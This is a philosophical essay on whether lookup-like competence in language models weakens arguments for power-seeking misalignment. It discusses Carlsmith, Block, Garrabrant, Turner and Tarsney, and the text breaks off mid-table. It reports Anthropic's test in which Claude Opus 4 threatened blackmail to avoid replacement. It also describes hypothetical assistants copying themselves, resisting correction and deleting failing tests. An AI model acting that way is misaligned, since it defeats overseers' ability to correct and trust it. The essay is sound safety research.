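# Does Lookup-Like Competence in AI Systems Weaken or Strengthen Misalignment Risk Arguments?

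## The misalignment argument and what lookup-like competence means

Misalignment means that an AI system's aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. The best-known argument that it could end in catastrophe is that a capable system pursuing the wrong goal would have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and AI agents, are not clear examples of such goal-pursuing systems. Some researchers think they succeed mostly through lookup-like competence, which means matching a situation to responses picked up in training, with little working out of what would achieve a goal. Researchers disagree about whether such competence weakens the argument or only changes the reasons for worry.

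Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to write software and negotiate with suppliers by email. The assistant does both jobs well, almost entirely by adapting what worked in similar cases from its training data, which included millions of programs and many negotiations. It then reads an email from a manager saying that a newer model will take over its work on Friday. It has access to the mail server and the code repository. It could carry on as usual, write handover notes, argue for a postponement, or copy itself to another machine.

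The source of the assistant's skill does not fully settle whether it would resist being replaced. If it never compares consequences against an aim, it has no aim that Friday's changeover would frustrate, so the usual reason for expecting resistance does not apply. But it learned its responses from people, and people about to lose their jobs have written about both gracious handovers and sabotage. Which of these the email brings out depends on what the model matches it to, and the assistant's record as a programmer and negotiator is poor evidence of what that will be.

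Anthropic ran a similar test on its model Claude Opus 4. It gave the model emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model often threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic then tried various scenarios on 16 models from several developers and found misaligned behaviour across them. The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic wrote in its own *Agentic Misalignment* that it knew of no such case in real use at the time. We can't tell from the blackmail alone whether a model had weighed what blackmail would achieve or had continued a story whose details suggested it.

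### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, presents a leading version of the power-seeking argument. The argument has six steps, and each assumes that the earlier ones hold. The labels in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) by Thorstad, a critic of the argument.

| Step | Claim about the period to 2070 | Assumption about goals |
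|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness becomes feasible and affordable | Enters by definition, since planning here means pursuing objectives |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | Enters indirectly: useful work has to call for planning, or training has to produce it anyway |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet look attractive to deploy | Enters directly: the trouble comes from the system's objectives |
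| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems meet situations where they do seek power, with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | Enters directly: power serves those objectives |
| Disempowerment | Some of this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Nothing new, but the systems have to keep working against correction |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | None |

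Carlsmith defines advanced capabilities as outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. A system has strategic awareness if it plans with models that represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power. In 2021 he put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5%, a figure he called highly unstable, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

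Instrumental convergence links bad objectives to power-seeking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this thesis prominent: resources, survival and similar means serve most final goals, so many agents will pursue them. As Thorstad points out, the leading defences of Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking both rely on it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates these two steps in terms of goals: some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and some of those systems will seek power to achieve them.

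Goals also matter, less explicitly, in Disempowerment. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. A system that does not seek power can cause a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. Someone who doubts that language models have goals is therefore doubting several parts of the argument.

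However, Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner requires less than his critics sometimes suppose. Such a system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It need not contain an explicit objective function, maximise expected utility, plan in all circumstances, or keep the same objectives across them. It only has to come close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. He grants that a person who pulls a hand off a hot stove is running something like an if-then rule. But all complex thinking consists of simpler steps of that sort, so finding heuristics underneath a behaviour does not settle whether the behaviour resembles planning a trip. On this definition, showing that a model consists of learned routines would not refute Possibility. The objector would also have to show that the routines do not together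 behave like a planner.

In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that does not refer to goals. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome across many complex circumstances, and we have grounds to expect it to do the same in a new one. If power would promote the outcome there, we should expect the system to seek power. This version depends almost entirely on the expectation that the behaviour will carry over, and Carlsmith concedes that the case is weaker if training selected for the outcome without visible power-seeking. He thinks the argument is strongest when it includes planning.

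### Three grades of lookup-likeness

People who call a language model a lookup table may have any of three quite different machines in mind.

The extreme case is a literal stored table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a team that lists every conversation a typist could get through in an hour in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. The list is very long but finite. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin exactly as the current one has, picks one at random and types its next sentence. A giant lookup table is a machine of this general kind, with a stored output for every possible input history. If the assistant in the example were such a table, somebody would have written its reply to the manager's email in advance, and what it did on Friday would be whatever that person had entered.

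A memorised repertoire is smaller, so it has to be applied to cases it doesn't contain. In an unfinished note, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. In Cunningham's example, a typical model would be far better at ordinary chess than at a version with altered rules, while a typical person might be somewhat better. Models can still manage a rare task that splits into common ones, such as a request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia. However, Cunningham gives no independent measure of similarity, so a defender of the theory can attribute almost any success to a hidden resemblance, and the allowance for splitting tasks makes this easier still. The comparison between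 models and people can at least be tested. An assistant with this kind of competence would treat the email as the nearest thing it knows, which might be an ordinary staff change or a science-fiction story about a computer facing shutdown.

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* defends the view that a model stores a vast number of small circuits, rather than answers, and selects and combines a few of them on the spot. A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable computation. Combining circuits can produce responses that nobody ever wrote. For example, the assistant might combine a circuit for noticing deadlines with one for finding leverage in a negotiation and another for drafting firm letters, and produce a threat with no counterpart in its training data.

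Planning is choosing an action by representing its possible consequences and comparing them against a goal. Suppose the manager adds that the changeover will go ahead only if a certain supplier contract is still unsigned on Friday. A planner whose aim requires it to stay in service would try to get the contract signed by then. If the email said "signed" instead of "unsigned", the planner would try to delay the signing. A system relying on a memorised repertoire would probably respond to both emails in the same way, because they look alike, unless its training had included cases that depended on this distinction.

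The line between planning and combined circuits is much less clear. Carlsmith allows that a planner may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. He counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, as a planner, and he excludes thermostats. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft with complex and flexible long-range strategies, is a planner. A model that writes an excellent business plan when a user asks for one qualifies only if it uses such plans to select its own actions in pursuit of its objectives.

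### How language models acquire and run their routines

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust billions of numerical settings in a network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. A model that predicts such text has to learn something about how people code, bargain, plead and threaten. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

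Pretraining favours resemblance to human text, while reinforcement learning favours results, however the model reaches them. Reinforcement learning is therefore the more natural place to look for goal pursuit that goes beyond imitation. The division isn't strict, though. Carlsmith thinks that training a sufficiently sophisticated system merely to predict text could produce planning inside it, without the developers expecting it or even being able to tell.

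A trained model produces each token in a single forward pass, which runs the text so far through the network's layers once. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* explains that the network has a long list of numbers at each position in the text, and that every layer uses this list and adds to it. Attention layers carry information between positions, so an earlier word can affect a later one, while other layers look up or transform information at a single position. Because the number of layers is fixed, only a limited number of steps can follow one another within a pass.

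Chain of thought lets a model do more sequential computation than one pass allows, because the model can read the intermediate text it has written and build on it over hundreds or thousands of further passes. The case for small circuits depends heavily on how little sequential computation one pass can do. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* acknowledges that it has not yet worked out how long chains of thought affect its view, and that they might make the whole view moot. Evidence that a model cannot plan within one pass is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent can plan when it writes notes to itself for hours.

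### Two claims and three questions about risk

Sceptics claim that models can be highly capable without pursuing coherent goals, meaning aims that explain a system's choices across many situations and over time. If so, the power-seeking argument applies poorly to such models. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* says that its author would have expected, in 2019, that systems as able as those of early 2026 would be almost uncontrollable optimisers. Instead, the author saw "capable behavior without apparent agent structure". The essay also gives the obvious rejoinder that we should wait, because the models may have been turning into full agents just then, and the trouble would show within about five years.

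Defenders of the opposing claim argue that lookup-like systems remain dangerous for two separate reasons. The first is that a model may imitate the people it learned from. Much human text records people pursuing goals, including people who guard their positions or try to gain more power, and a model that learned its routines from such text may act the same way without having any lasting aim. The second is that its routines may fail off distribution, in situations that differ in relevant ways from those met in training. A routine may simply break, or it may show goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent but pursues an aim that only coincided with the intended one in training. Carlsmith gives the example of a maze-solver whose training mazes all had a green arrow at the exit. If the arrow is moved, the system may navigate expertly to the arrow instead of the exit. One commenter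 on the circuits essay had a related worry about safety training, and expected any alignment of small circuits to hold only in familiar conditions.

Evidence for one route gives little support to the other. If imitation is the main danger, misbehaviour should look recognisably human, and developers can search the training data for its sources. A system that breaks down in strange conditions may behave in ways no person would.

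Much of the disagreement also comes from treating three questions about risk as one. The first is how likely an AI system is to make a deliberate bid for power. Carlsmith's probability estimate concerns catastrophe by this path, and the sceptical claim bears on it most directly. An imitated threat is hard to classify here. The act itself is power-seeking, meaning that the system acts to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from interference beyond what its task permits. But Disempowerment requires sustained resistance, and a threat that the model drops a moment later falls far short of that.

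AI systems could cause serious harm without trying to take control, and their goals may have no part in it. Carlsmith describes a system in charge of an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. He attributes the fault to the system's objectives, but a badly matched routine would have the same effect. A person with bad intentions can also direct a capable system that has no aims of its own. Someone could therefore accept the sceptical claim in full and think an AI bid for control much less likely, yet barely change their estimate of overall harm.

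The remaining question is how well tests before release predict what a system does afterwards. A planner with something to hide might behave well in a test because it expects to gain from passing, while a lookup-like system might do so because the test resembles situations in which its training favoured good behaviour. Some recent findings suggest that tests can predict later behaviour poorly in practice. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that training data describing how evaluations work led models to score as safer on benchmarks, and that simulated deployments measured misbehaviour more accurately. Neither result shows whether the models were planners or lookup-like. If behaviour does depend on resemblance, a model's good behaviour across a thousand test cases is weak evidence about how it will behave in a situation that resembles none of them.

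## What lookup-table thought experiments show about behaviour and structure

A giant lookup table is the easiest lookup-like system to reason about because we know that all it does is retrieve stored outputs. Philosophers have mostly used such tables to ask whether a machine that behaves intelligently must be intelligent. They also help us examine whether a system that behaves like a power-seeking agent must have an agent's inner workings, and how much it matters for risk if it doesn't.

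### Block's machine

Block's machine takes each reply from a stored list of sensible conversations. He meant it as a counterexample to one version of the idea behind the Turing test, that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever a questioner types. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's machine can respond sensibly for an hour, yet he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list.

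Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He didn't claim to know what kind of processing is needed, except that it must have a certain richness, which might involve general principles of learning and problem-solving. He also extended the argument beyond conversation. An intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of sights and sounds. A robot with that list would act like a person in every situation, but Block would still deny that it was intelligent.

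Not everyone accepts this. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a program which runs for only an hour passes through finitely many states, so someone could automatically convert an intelligent program into a table of everything it would say. McDermott regards such a table as an optimised version of the original, and thinks that anyone who credits the original with beliefs should credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows its lack of intelligence. We can assess how dangerous a table would be without settling these disagreements.

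### Why a table could be as dangerous as an agent

Suppose that the assistant from the earlier example, whose manager emails to say that a newer model will replace it on Friday, is a giant lookup table. The people who built the table filled in every entry with what a determined power-seeker would do. The entry for the manager's email is a command that copies the system to another machine. Another entry covers what to do if an engineer finds the copy and starts deleting files. On every input the table covers, it issues the same commands as the power-seeker would, and the mail server responds to those commands in the same way whatever produced them.

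Block's example of a chess cheat fits this case, although he used it for another purpose. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He may be a hopeless player, but each grandmaster still has to beat grandmaster moves. Learning how Jones does it would not improve their position on the board, although it would lower their opinion of him.

So a system can lack everything Block meant by intelligence and still do all the harm that a power-seeker would do. Even the sustained resistance that Carlsmith's Disempowerment step requires could come from a table, provided that its entries cover people's attempts to correct the system. But if the people filling the table had asked what a gracious colleague would do, the assistant would write its handover notes and stop on Friday. Knowing that a system is a lookup table does not tell us which of these behaviours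 its entries would produce.

The table resembles the power-seeker only as long as it has an entry for whatever the engineer tries. When it has none, it can only return an error or a default output its designers chose, whereas a planner could work out a new response.

### Garrabrant's question and the history of the table

Somebody or something had to put the power-seeker's moves into the table. This matters for the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the attempt to say precisely what an agent is), raised the question in a short 2019 post. According to the reference page *Agent structure problem*, it became popular when another researcher, John Wentworth, described his own version and offered a bounty for progress.

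Garrabrant suggested that an agent-like architecture might be one that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. That is close to what planning means here. The giant lookup table behaves like an agent but searches only for a matching entry. Garrabrant argued that it is not a direct counterexample, because using an agent-like architecture might be the only way to produce such a table. Similarly, he said that a program that prints every possible table would print the power-seeker's table, but it might take an agent to pick it out. His fuller conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

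The conjecture must have exceptions. Block remarks in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, and a table with that origin would neither contain an agent nor have been produced by one. But McDermott notes that all but an infinitesimal fraction of possible tables print gibberish, so an accident is very unlikely to produce a useful one. Garrabrant himself thought the conjecture was more likely to hold as a claim about probabilities.

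McDermott and Block disagree about how much it matters that people wrote the table's replies. McDermott starts with an actor who types replies to the judge while pretending to be somebody's aunt. In the next version, a crowd of actors records replies to every possible remark just before the judge makes one. Then they record two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott finds no step at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he treats the finished table as a mere conduit for them. Block thinks questioning the table is really different from talking to the actors, because no signal from the judge ever reaches the people who thought up the replies.

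Block's difference matters for safety. A live actor can respond to a new countermeasure, and we can bargain with the actor or threaten consequences. If the actors finished recording their replies last year, they have already made all their choices. A table might contain a reply to a bargain or a threat, but nobody is there to revise that reply.

Language models have many agents in their causal history. People wrote the training text, often in pursuit of goals, and developers chose the training tasks. Training is also a kind of search for network settings that score well. So even if Garrabrant's full conjecture were proved, we could not infer from a model's agent-like behaviour that the model itself plans, because the agents that the conjecture requires might be the people who wrote the text.

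In the discussion of Garrabrant's question, someone raised the Sphex wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. Perhaps the wasp is only part of an agent, and evolution did the searching. Garrabrant wanted his definition to be broad enough to include evolution. However, he suspected that evolution might not get far beyond wasp-like behaviour without producing a creature that does some searching of its own, though he offered this only as a possibility. If he is right and training is like evolution in this respect, very flexible behaviour would be evidence of planning inside a model. The thought experiment doesn't show how flexible the behaviour would have to be.

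### How big the table would have to be

So far the table could be any size, but real models have limited memory. A history of 20 tokens is about as long as an ordinary sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ such histories, or about 10⁹⁴, and the table needs an entry for each. A model with a trillion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Specifying one token out of 50,000 takes just under 16 bits, so the model has room for only about a trillion of the 10⁹⁴ entries, even if each entry is just the next token.

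| Length of history | Possible histories | Bits needed to store one next token for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 5 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10⁵ |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20 tokens | 9.5 × 10⁹³ | 1.5 × 10⁹⁵ |

The model has too few bits to store an entry for every possible three-token history. Counting every possible history overstates the difficulty somewhat, because most strings of tokens are nonsense that nobody will ever type. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses the estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word. At that rate, there are about 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², plausible histories of 20 tokens (roughly 15 words). That is still more than two billion times the number of bits in the model.

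The table becomes absurdly large for longer conversations. Shieber generously assumes that the accessible universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, and calculates that a table covering about 140 words of conversation, which people can say in under a minute, would exceed that capacity. McDermott estimates that a table for an hour of typed conversation would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes.

Block estimated that his machine would need to store around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The size largely didn't concern him, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But someone who calls an actual language model a lookup table is making a claim about a physical system, and no physical system could store a table that large.

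If a model responds sensibly to far more histories than it could store separately, it has to use the same parameters for many of them. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but long multiplication needs only the 100 products of single digits, along with rules for lining up and carrying. For twelve-digit numbers, the table grows to about 8 × 10²³ entries, while the method stays the same. The method needs so few stored products because the cases share structure. A system can exploit that structure only if it treats different inputs as alike in some respect or works out answers from the parts of the inputs.

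The calculation rules out only the literal table, so it shows less about planning than it may appear to. The school method compresses a huge table and has no goal. A memorised repertoire also compresses, by treating similar cases similarly, and so does a store of small circuits. The calculation also leaves room for a lot of memorisation, since a trillion entries would cover many common situations. A model might retrieve its answers to everyday requests almost word for word and still have to use another method for an email that nobody has written before.

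### Ruling out a table and predicting what comes next

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns the point about size into a test. Suppose a sealed box takes in and returns strings, and seems to be computing some function *f*. Correct answers alone can't show that it isn't using a table, because for any finite set of questions there is a table that contains the right answers. Knowing the length of the program in the box helps, because a program that computes *f* has a fixed length however many questions we ask, whereas a table has to grow with every new question it answers correctly.

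The essay works out the shortest possible table, and allows for compression. If we have tested *N* inputs, the table has 2*N* cells, one for each input and one for each output. Suppose that a particular string *i* fills *nᵢ* of those cells. The most efficient code gives short labels to common strings and long labels to rare ones, and it gives string *i* a label of log₂(2*N*/*nᵢ*) bits. Adding up all the cells gives a minimum length of

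*L* = Σ *nᵢ* log₂(2*N*/*nᵢ*) bits.

If no string appears twice, this becomes 2*N* log₂(2*N*). A box that passes all *N* tests with a program shorter than *L* is not a table. For a program of 10,000 bits, just over 500 tests are enough to rule out a table. For the trillion-parameter model, it would take about 200 billion tests, with no question or answer repeated.

Shieber's argument reaches the same conclusion faster by sampling. Suppose we draw 1,000 conversations at random from all possible ones, and a system responds sensibly in at least three quarters of them. The chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is then about 1 in 10²⁷. Even if conversations last only a minute or so, half of them is far more than any table could store. A modest number of tests can therefore support a conclusion about a vast number of untested cases.

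Readers of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* objected, with good reason, that the line between computing and looking up is blurred. To square a number's last digit, for example, a program might isolate the digit and then look up its square in a ten-row table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* counts this as computing the function, because a program of fixed length gets every case right, but the program still contains a table. A commenter concluded that almost all real programs are mixtures, and that knowing which algorithm a program runs is nearly always more useful than knowing whether it is a lookup table. This seems right, and it applies to language models too, because showing that a model is not a giant table leaves open most of what we want to know about it.

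The same commenter asked why anyone should care how a box works if its outputs are correct. The author agreed that there is little reason to care if two programs give the same output for every conceivable input. But if there are more possible inputs than entries in a finite table, the table must differ from *f* on at least one input, even if the two have agreed on every test so far. The author's example is two AI systems that do equally well in training, though one has learned to compute the best strategy and the other has stored it as a table. We should expect them to behave differently in a new environment.

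The main reason for a safety researcher to care about structure is that two assistants, one that plans and one that retrieves, could behave identically in every test and still respond differently to an untested email, such as the one about the unsigned supplier contract. The retrieving assistant's response might be harmless, or it might be worse than anything the planner would do.

Even when we can sample a system's behaviour, we still need to know about its structure, because Shieber's argument is about what a system does in most cases and safety often depends on rare ones. If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without misbehaving, its misbehaviour rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 incidents in a million conversations. The tests don't give us even that estimate for situations unlike those tested, so there we need some idea of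 how the system produces its behaviour.

### From possible systems to trained ones

Garrabrant's question would be much more useful if limits on size forced capable systems to be planners. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which describes a small research team's work in 2024, explores how one might prove something like this. It tentatively defines agent structure as a model of the world, a part that uses the model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among those outcomes. The plan is to run every policy (any rule that turns observations into actions) in a wide range of environments and keep the ones that perform well. A limit on the length of a policy's description then removes the lookup tables, because the number of rows they need grows exponentially with the length of the run. Adding environments for which a given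 table has no rows can also remove it.

The team hoped for a result that would give the minimum agent structure a model must contain, based on its size, running time and performance. It reports that it does not yet have even a conjecture, because most of the terms are still undefined, and it accepts that some compact policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure. It also gives a simple example of success without planning. In a maze without loops, following the left-hand wall always leads to the exit eventually. This short rule works in every such maze, but a system that follows it never considers where the exit might be. Many shortcuts like this should fail in more varied environments, but it is not known whether all of them would.

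Even a proof that planners are the only compact systems that succeed everywhere would have limited bearing on language models, which don't succeed everywhere. Thought experiments can show that something is possible, or that one property does not logically require another. Block's machine shows that behaviour alone never proves that a system plans, and the power-seeker's table shows that a system could cause the same harm as a planner without planning. Neither shows how likely training is to produce such a system. Training adjusts one network step by step rather than picking at random from all programs that fit in memory. It might produce the equivalent of a wall-follower, a large repertoire of cases, a planner, or some mixture that varies from task to task. To find out which, researchers have to look for planning inside trained networks and test models in situations unlike their training.

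## How much goal coherence the power-seeking argument needs

A trained model might pursue one aim for months, take up a new aim with every task, or have no aims at all. The power-seeking argument applies very differently to these cases, so we need to know how much planning the argument requires before looking for it inside a network.

### Bostrom's thesis and Thorstad's three claims

Bostrom's standard statement of instrumental convergence, from 2012, holds that some things would serve a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad points out that this statement joins a claim about goals to a claim about agents, and that the argument for catastrophe needs something stronger than either. He separates three claims:

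- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people who do pursue money do not want to rule the world.

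A lack of coherent goals first matters at Goal Pursuit. Whether Goal Realization is true doesn't depend on what any particular system is like. The password to the mail server would help anybody who wanted the assistant to stay in service after Friday, even if nobody wants that. Goal Pursuit also requires an agent that has a goal and takes the password because it would serve that goal. An assistant that never considers whether the consequences of its actions would serve a goal might still take the password, perhaps because the manager's email resembles the opening of a heist story. But instrumental convergence would not explain the theft or have given us a reason to predict it.

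Thorstad mentions this problem but sets it aside. He notes that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that AI systems have goals and optimise for them, often by maximising expected utility, and he cites the philosopher Adam Bales for the view that this assumption may not be obvious. His own argument concerns agents that have goals, usually several. A man who won't rob banks because he values fairness is coherent, since his values explain what he does in many situations. A lookup-like system would have no such values behind its behaviour.

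### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to formalize claims like Goal Pursuit. They model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more reward.

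Suppose the assistant faces a simplified version of its Friday decision. If it accepts shutdown, it enters a state it can never leave. If it stays on, it can go on to any one of three end states: a finished program, a signed supplier contract or a tidy archive. It then remains in that state forever, so over a long enough period only the reward for the end state matters. We draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state has the same chance of receiving the highest reward, and shutdown is optimal only when the highest reward happens to fall on it. If *R*₀ is the reward for shutdown and *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ are the others, then

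P(staying on is optimal) = P(max(*R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃) > *R*₀) = 3/4.

With 99 end states besides shutdown, the figure would be 99%. None of these reward functions rewards the assistant for survival itself. The assistant stays on because reaching the state it values most usually requires staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

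POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to each step relative to the one before. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction converts the total into reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, staying on gives the assistant a power of 0.75, the average for the best of three rewards, and shutting down gives it 0.5, the average for a single reward.

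The published theorems do not depend on independent rewards. If a reward function gives the four end states different values, we can assign those values to the states in 24 ways. Shutdown receives the highest value in 6 of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. This is roughly the sense in which "most" reward functions favour keeping options open in the paper. The general result requires the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

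All of this concerns optimal policies. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. A learned routine can be especially far from optimal in situations not included in training. Suppose the assistant's routine for any message about its replacement is to write handover notes and stop. It will stop under all 24 assignments, including the 18 in which another option would earn more. Training would correct this only if it included such messages and rewarded the assistant for what happened afterwards.

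An appendix to the paper measures power without assuming that the agent acts optimally. We wouldn't say that everyone has the power to win the lottery, even though anyone could choose the winning ticket. The appendix describes an environment with five end states, two of which an agent is extremely unlikely to discover. With evenly spread rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that can find three of the end states has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. Likewise, a lookup-like system gains from an option only if it has a routine for using it. The assistant might therefore have very little power in this sense, even with administrator access to every machine in the company.

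### Retargetability in place of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that optimality is not necessary. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing an input or parameter can redirect its behaviour towards different outcomes. Roughly, suppose that for every parameter setting that leads to shutdown, we can rearrange it in *n* ways that each lead to staying on, without ever producing the same new setting twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many lead to staying on as to shutdown. In the example with four end states, the parameter is the list of rewards. Whenever an optimal agent shuts down, we can swap the reward for shutdown with any of the other three and it will stay on, so *n* is 3.

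A procedure can meet this condition without being good at pursuing goals. One that picks an end state at random qualifies, since it stays on three quarters of the time whatever rewards we give it, but a "stubborn" procedure that always shuts down does not. One that always stays on qualifies trivially because it has no shutdown settings to rearrange, though we already knew from its rule that it would stay on. As with the giant lookup table, what a procedure does depends on what has been put into it.

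It also matters whether a procedure is retargetable over actions or over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player begins with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down. If a parameter can turn a procedure towards any of the five actions, most settings will make the player do something else and die. But if the parameter turns the procedure towards outcomes, such as which room the player ends up in, most settings will send the player down the ladder, because nearly all outcomes require it to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and less useful in practice.

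A language model produces different text when given a different prompt, but that alone is closer to retargetability over actions than over outcomes. The theorem would predict power-seeking only if asking for a different outcome made the model change whatever steps that outcome requires, including how it responds to an attempt to shut it down.

We could test this by comparing two requests made to the assistant before Friday's changeover. One user asks for a report by Thursday, and another asks for a supplier agreement that nobody can finish before next month and that no successor could take over. If prompts can retarget the assistant over outcomes, it should accept the changeover when asked for the report and try to delay it when asked for the agreement. If it writes handover notes in both cases, the prompt affects what it works on but not whether it accepts being replaced. The answer might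 also differ between subjects. An assistant with many routines for getting past obstacles in software might remove a failing test that blocks its program but never treat its own replacement as an obstacle. Turner and Tadepalli analyse planning and reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from their results how prompted language models behave.

If a model were retargetable over outcomes by prompts, the power-seeking argument could apply even if the model had no lasting goal of its own. Each prompt would give it an aim for the length of a task, and many of those aims could favour the same means, such as avoiding shutdown, because a model usually can't finish a task if it is switched off. However, the theorem is about how many possible settings favour those means, while people choose their prompts for particular purposes. Most tasks are finished long before a shutdown could interfere with them,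 and a prompt can tell the model to stop when asked.

Turner and Tadepalli mostly discuss retargeting through training, where the parameter is the reward function and the procedure is the whole training process. In their game example, the first room contains a key and a later room contains a sword. If an algorithm explores well enough to find both, we can change which item is worth more to train a player to stay in the first room or leave it. DQN, an earlier and weaker algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, partly because developers want training methods that work for many tasks.

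Developers can train the same pretrained network into a coding assistant or a negotiator, but DQN's failure suggests a limit on what this implies, because rewards in rooms that the player never enters cannot affect what DQN learns. Similarly, if the assistant never had a chance to avoid shutdown during training, rewards for what it might do after avoiding shutdown could not have taught it how to respond to Friday's email. Its response depends on how its training carries over to that situation. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that reward changes a network without ensuring that the network will try to maximise reward elsewhere. Their suggestion that advanced reinforcement learning will produce real power-seekers relies on a further speculation that very capable agents will develop internal goals and that different rewards will produce different goals.

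Lookup-like competence is therefore most reassuring for a model trained only on short tasks with familiar solutions. Training on long tasks with many different obstacles, where only the final result is rewarded, creates more opportunity for the kind of retargetability that matters to the power-seeking argument.

### Would agents pursue power by default?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to isolate what is true in the idea of instrumental convergence without assuming that agents collect rewards step by step. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. At each position, it has a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it could bring about through its later choices. An agent has more power when this set is wider.

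Tarsney represents our ignorance of what the agent wants by treating its utility function as randomly generated. The random process treats all outcomes alike and rules out no possible pattern of values, but it gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He then considers four ways one position might offer more power than another.

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice |
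|---|---|
| All of the other position's lotteries and some extra ones | More likely than not to choose more power |
| All of them, with room to move from each in every direction | Almost certain to choose more power |
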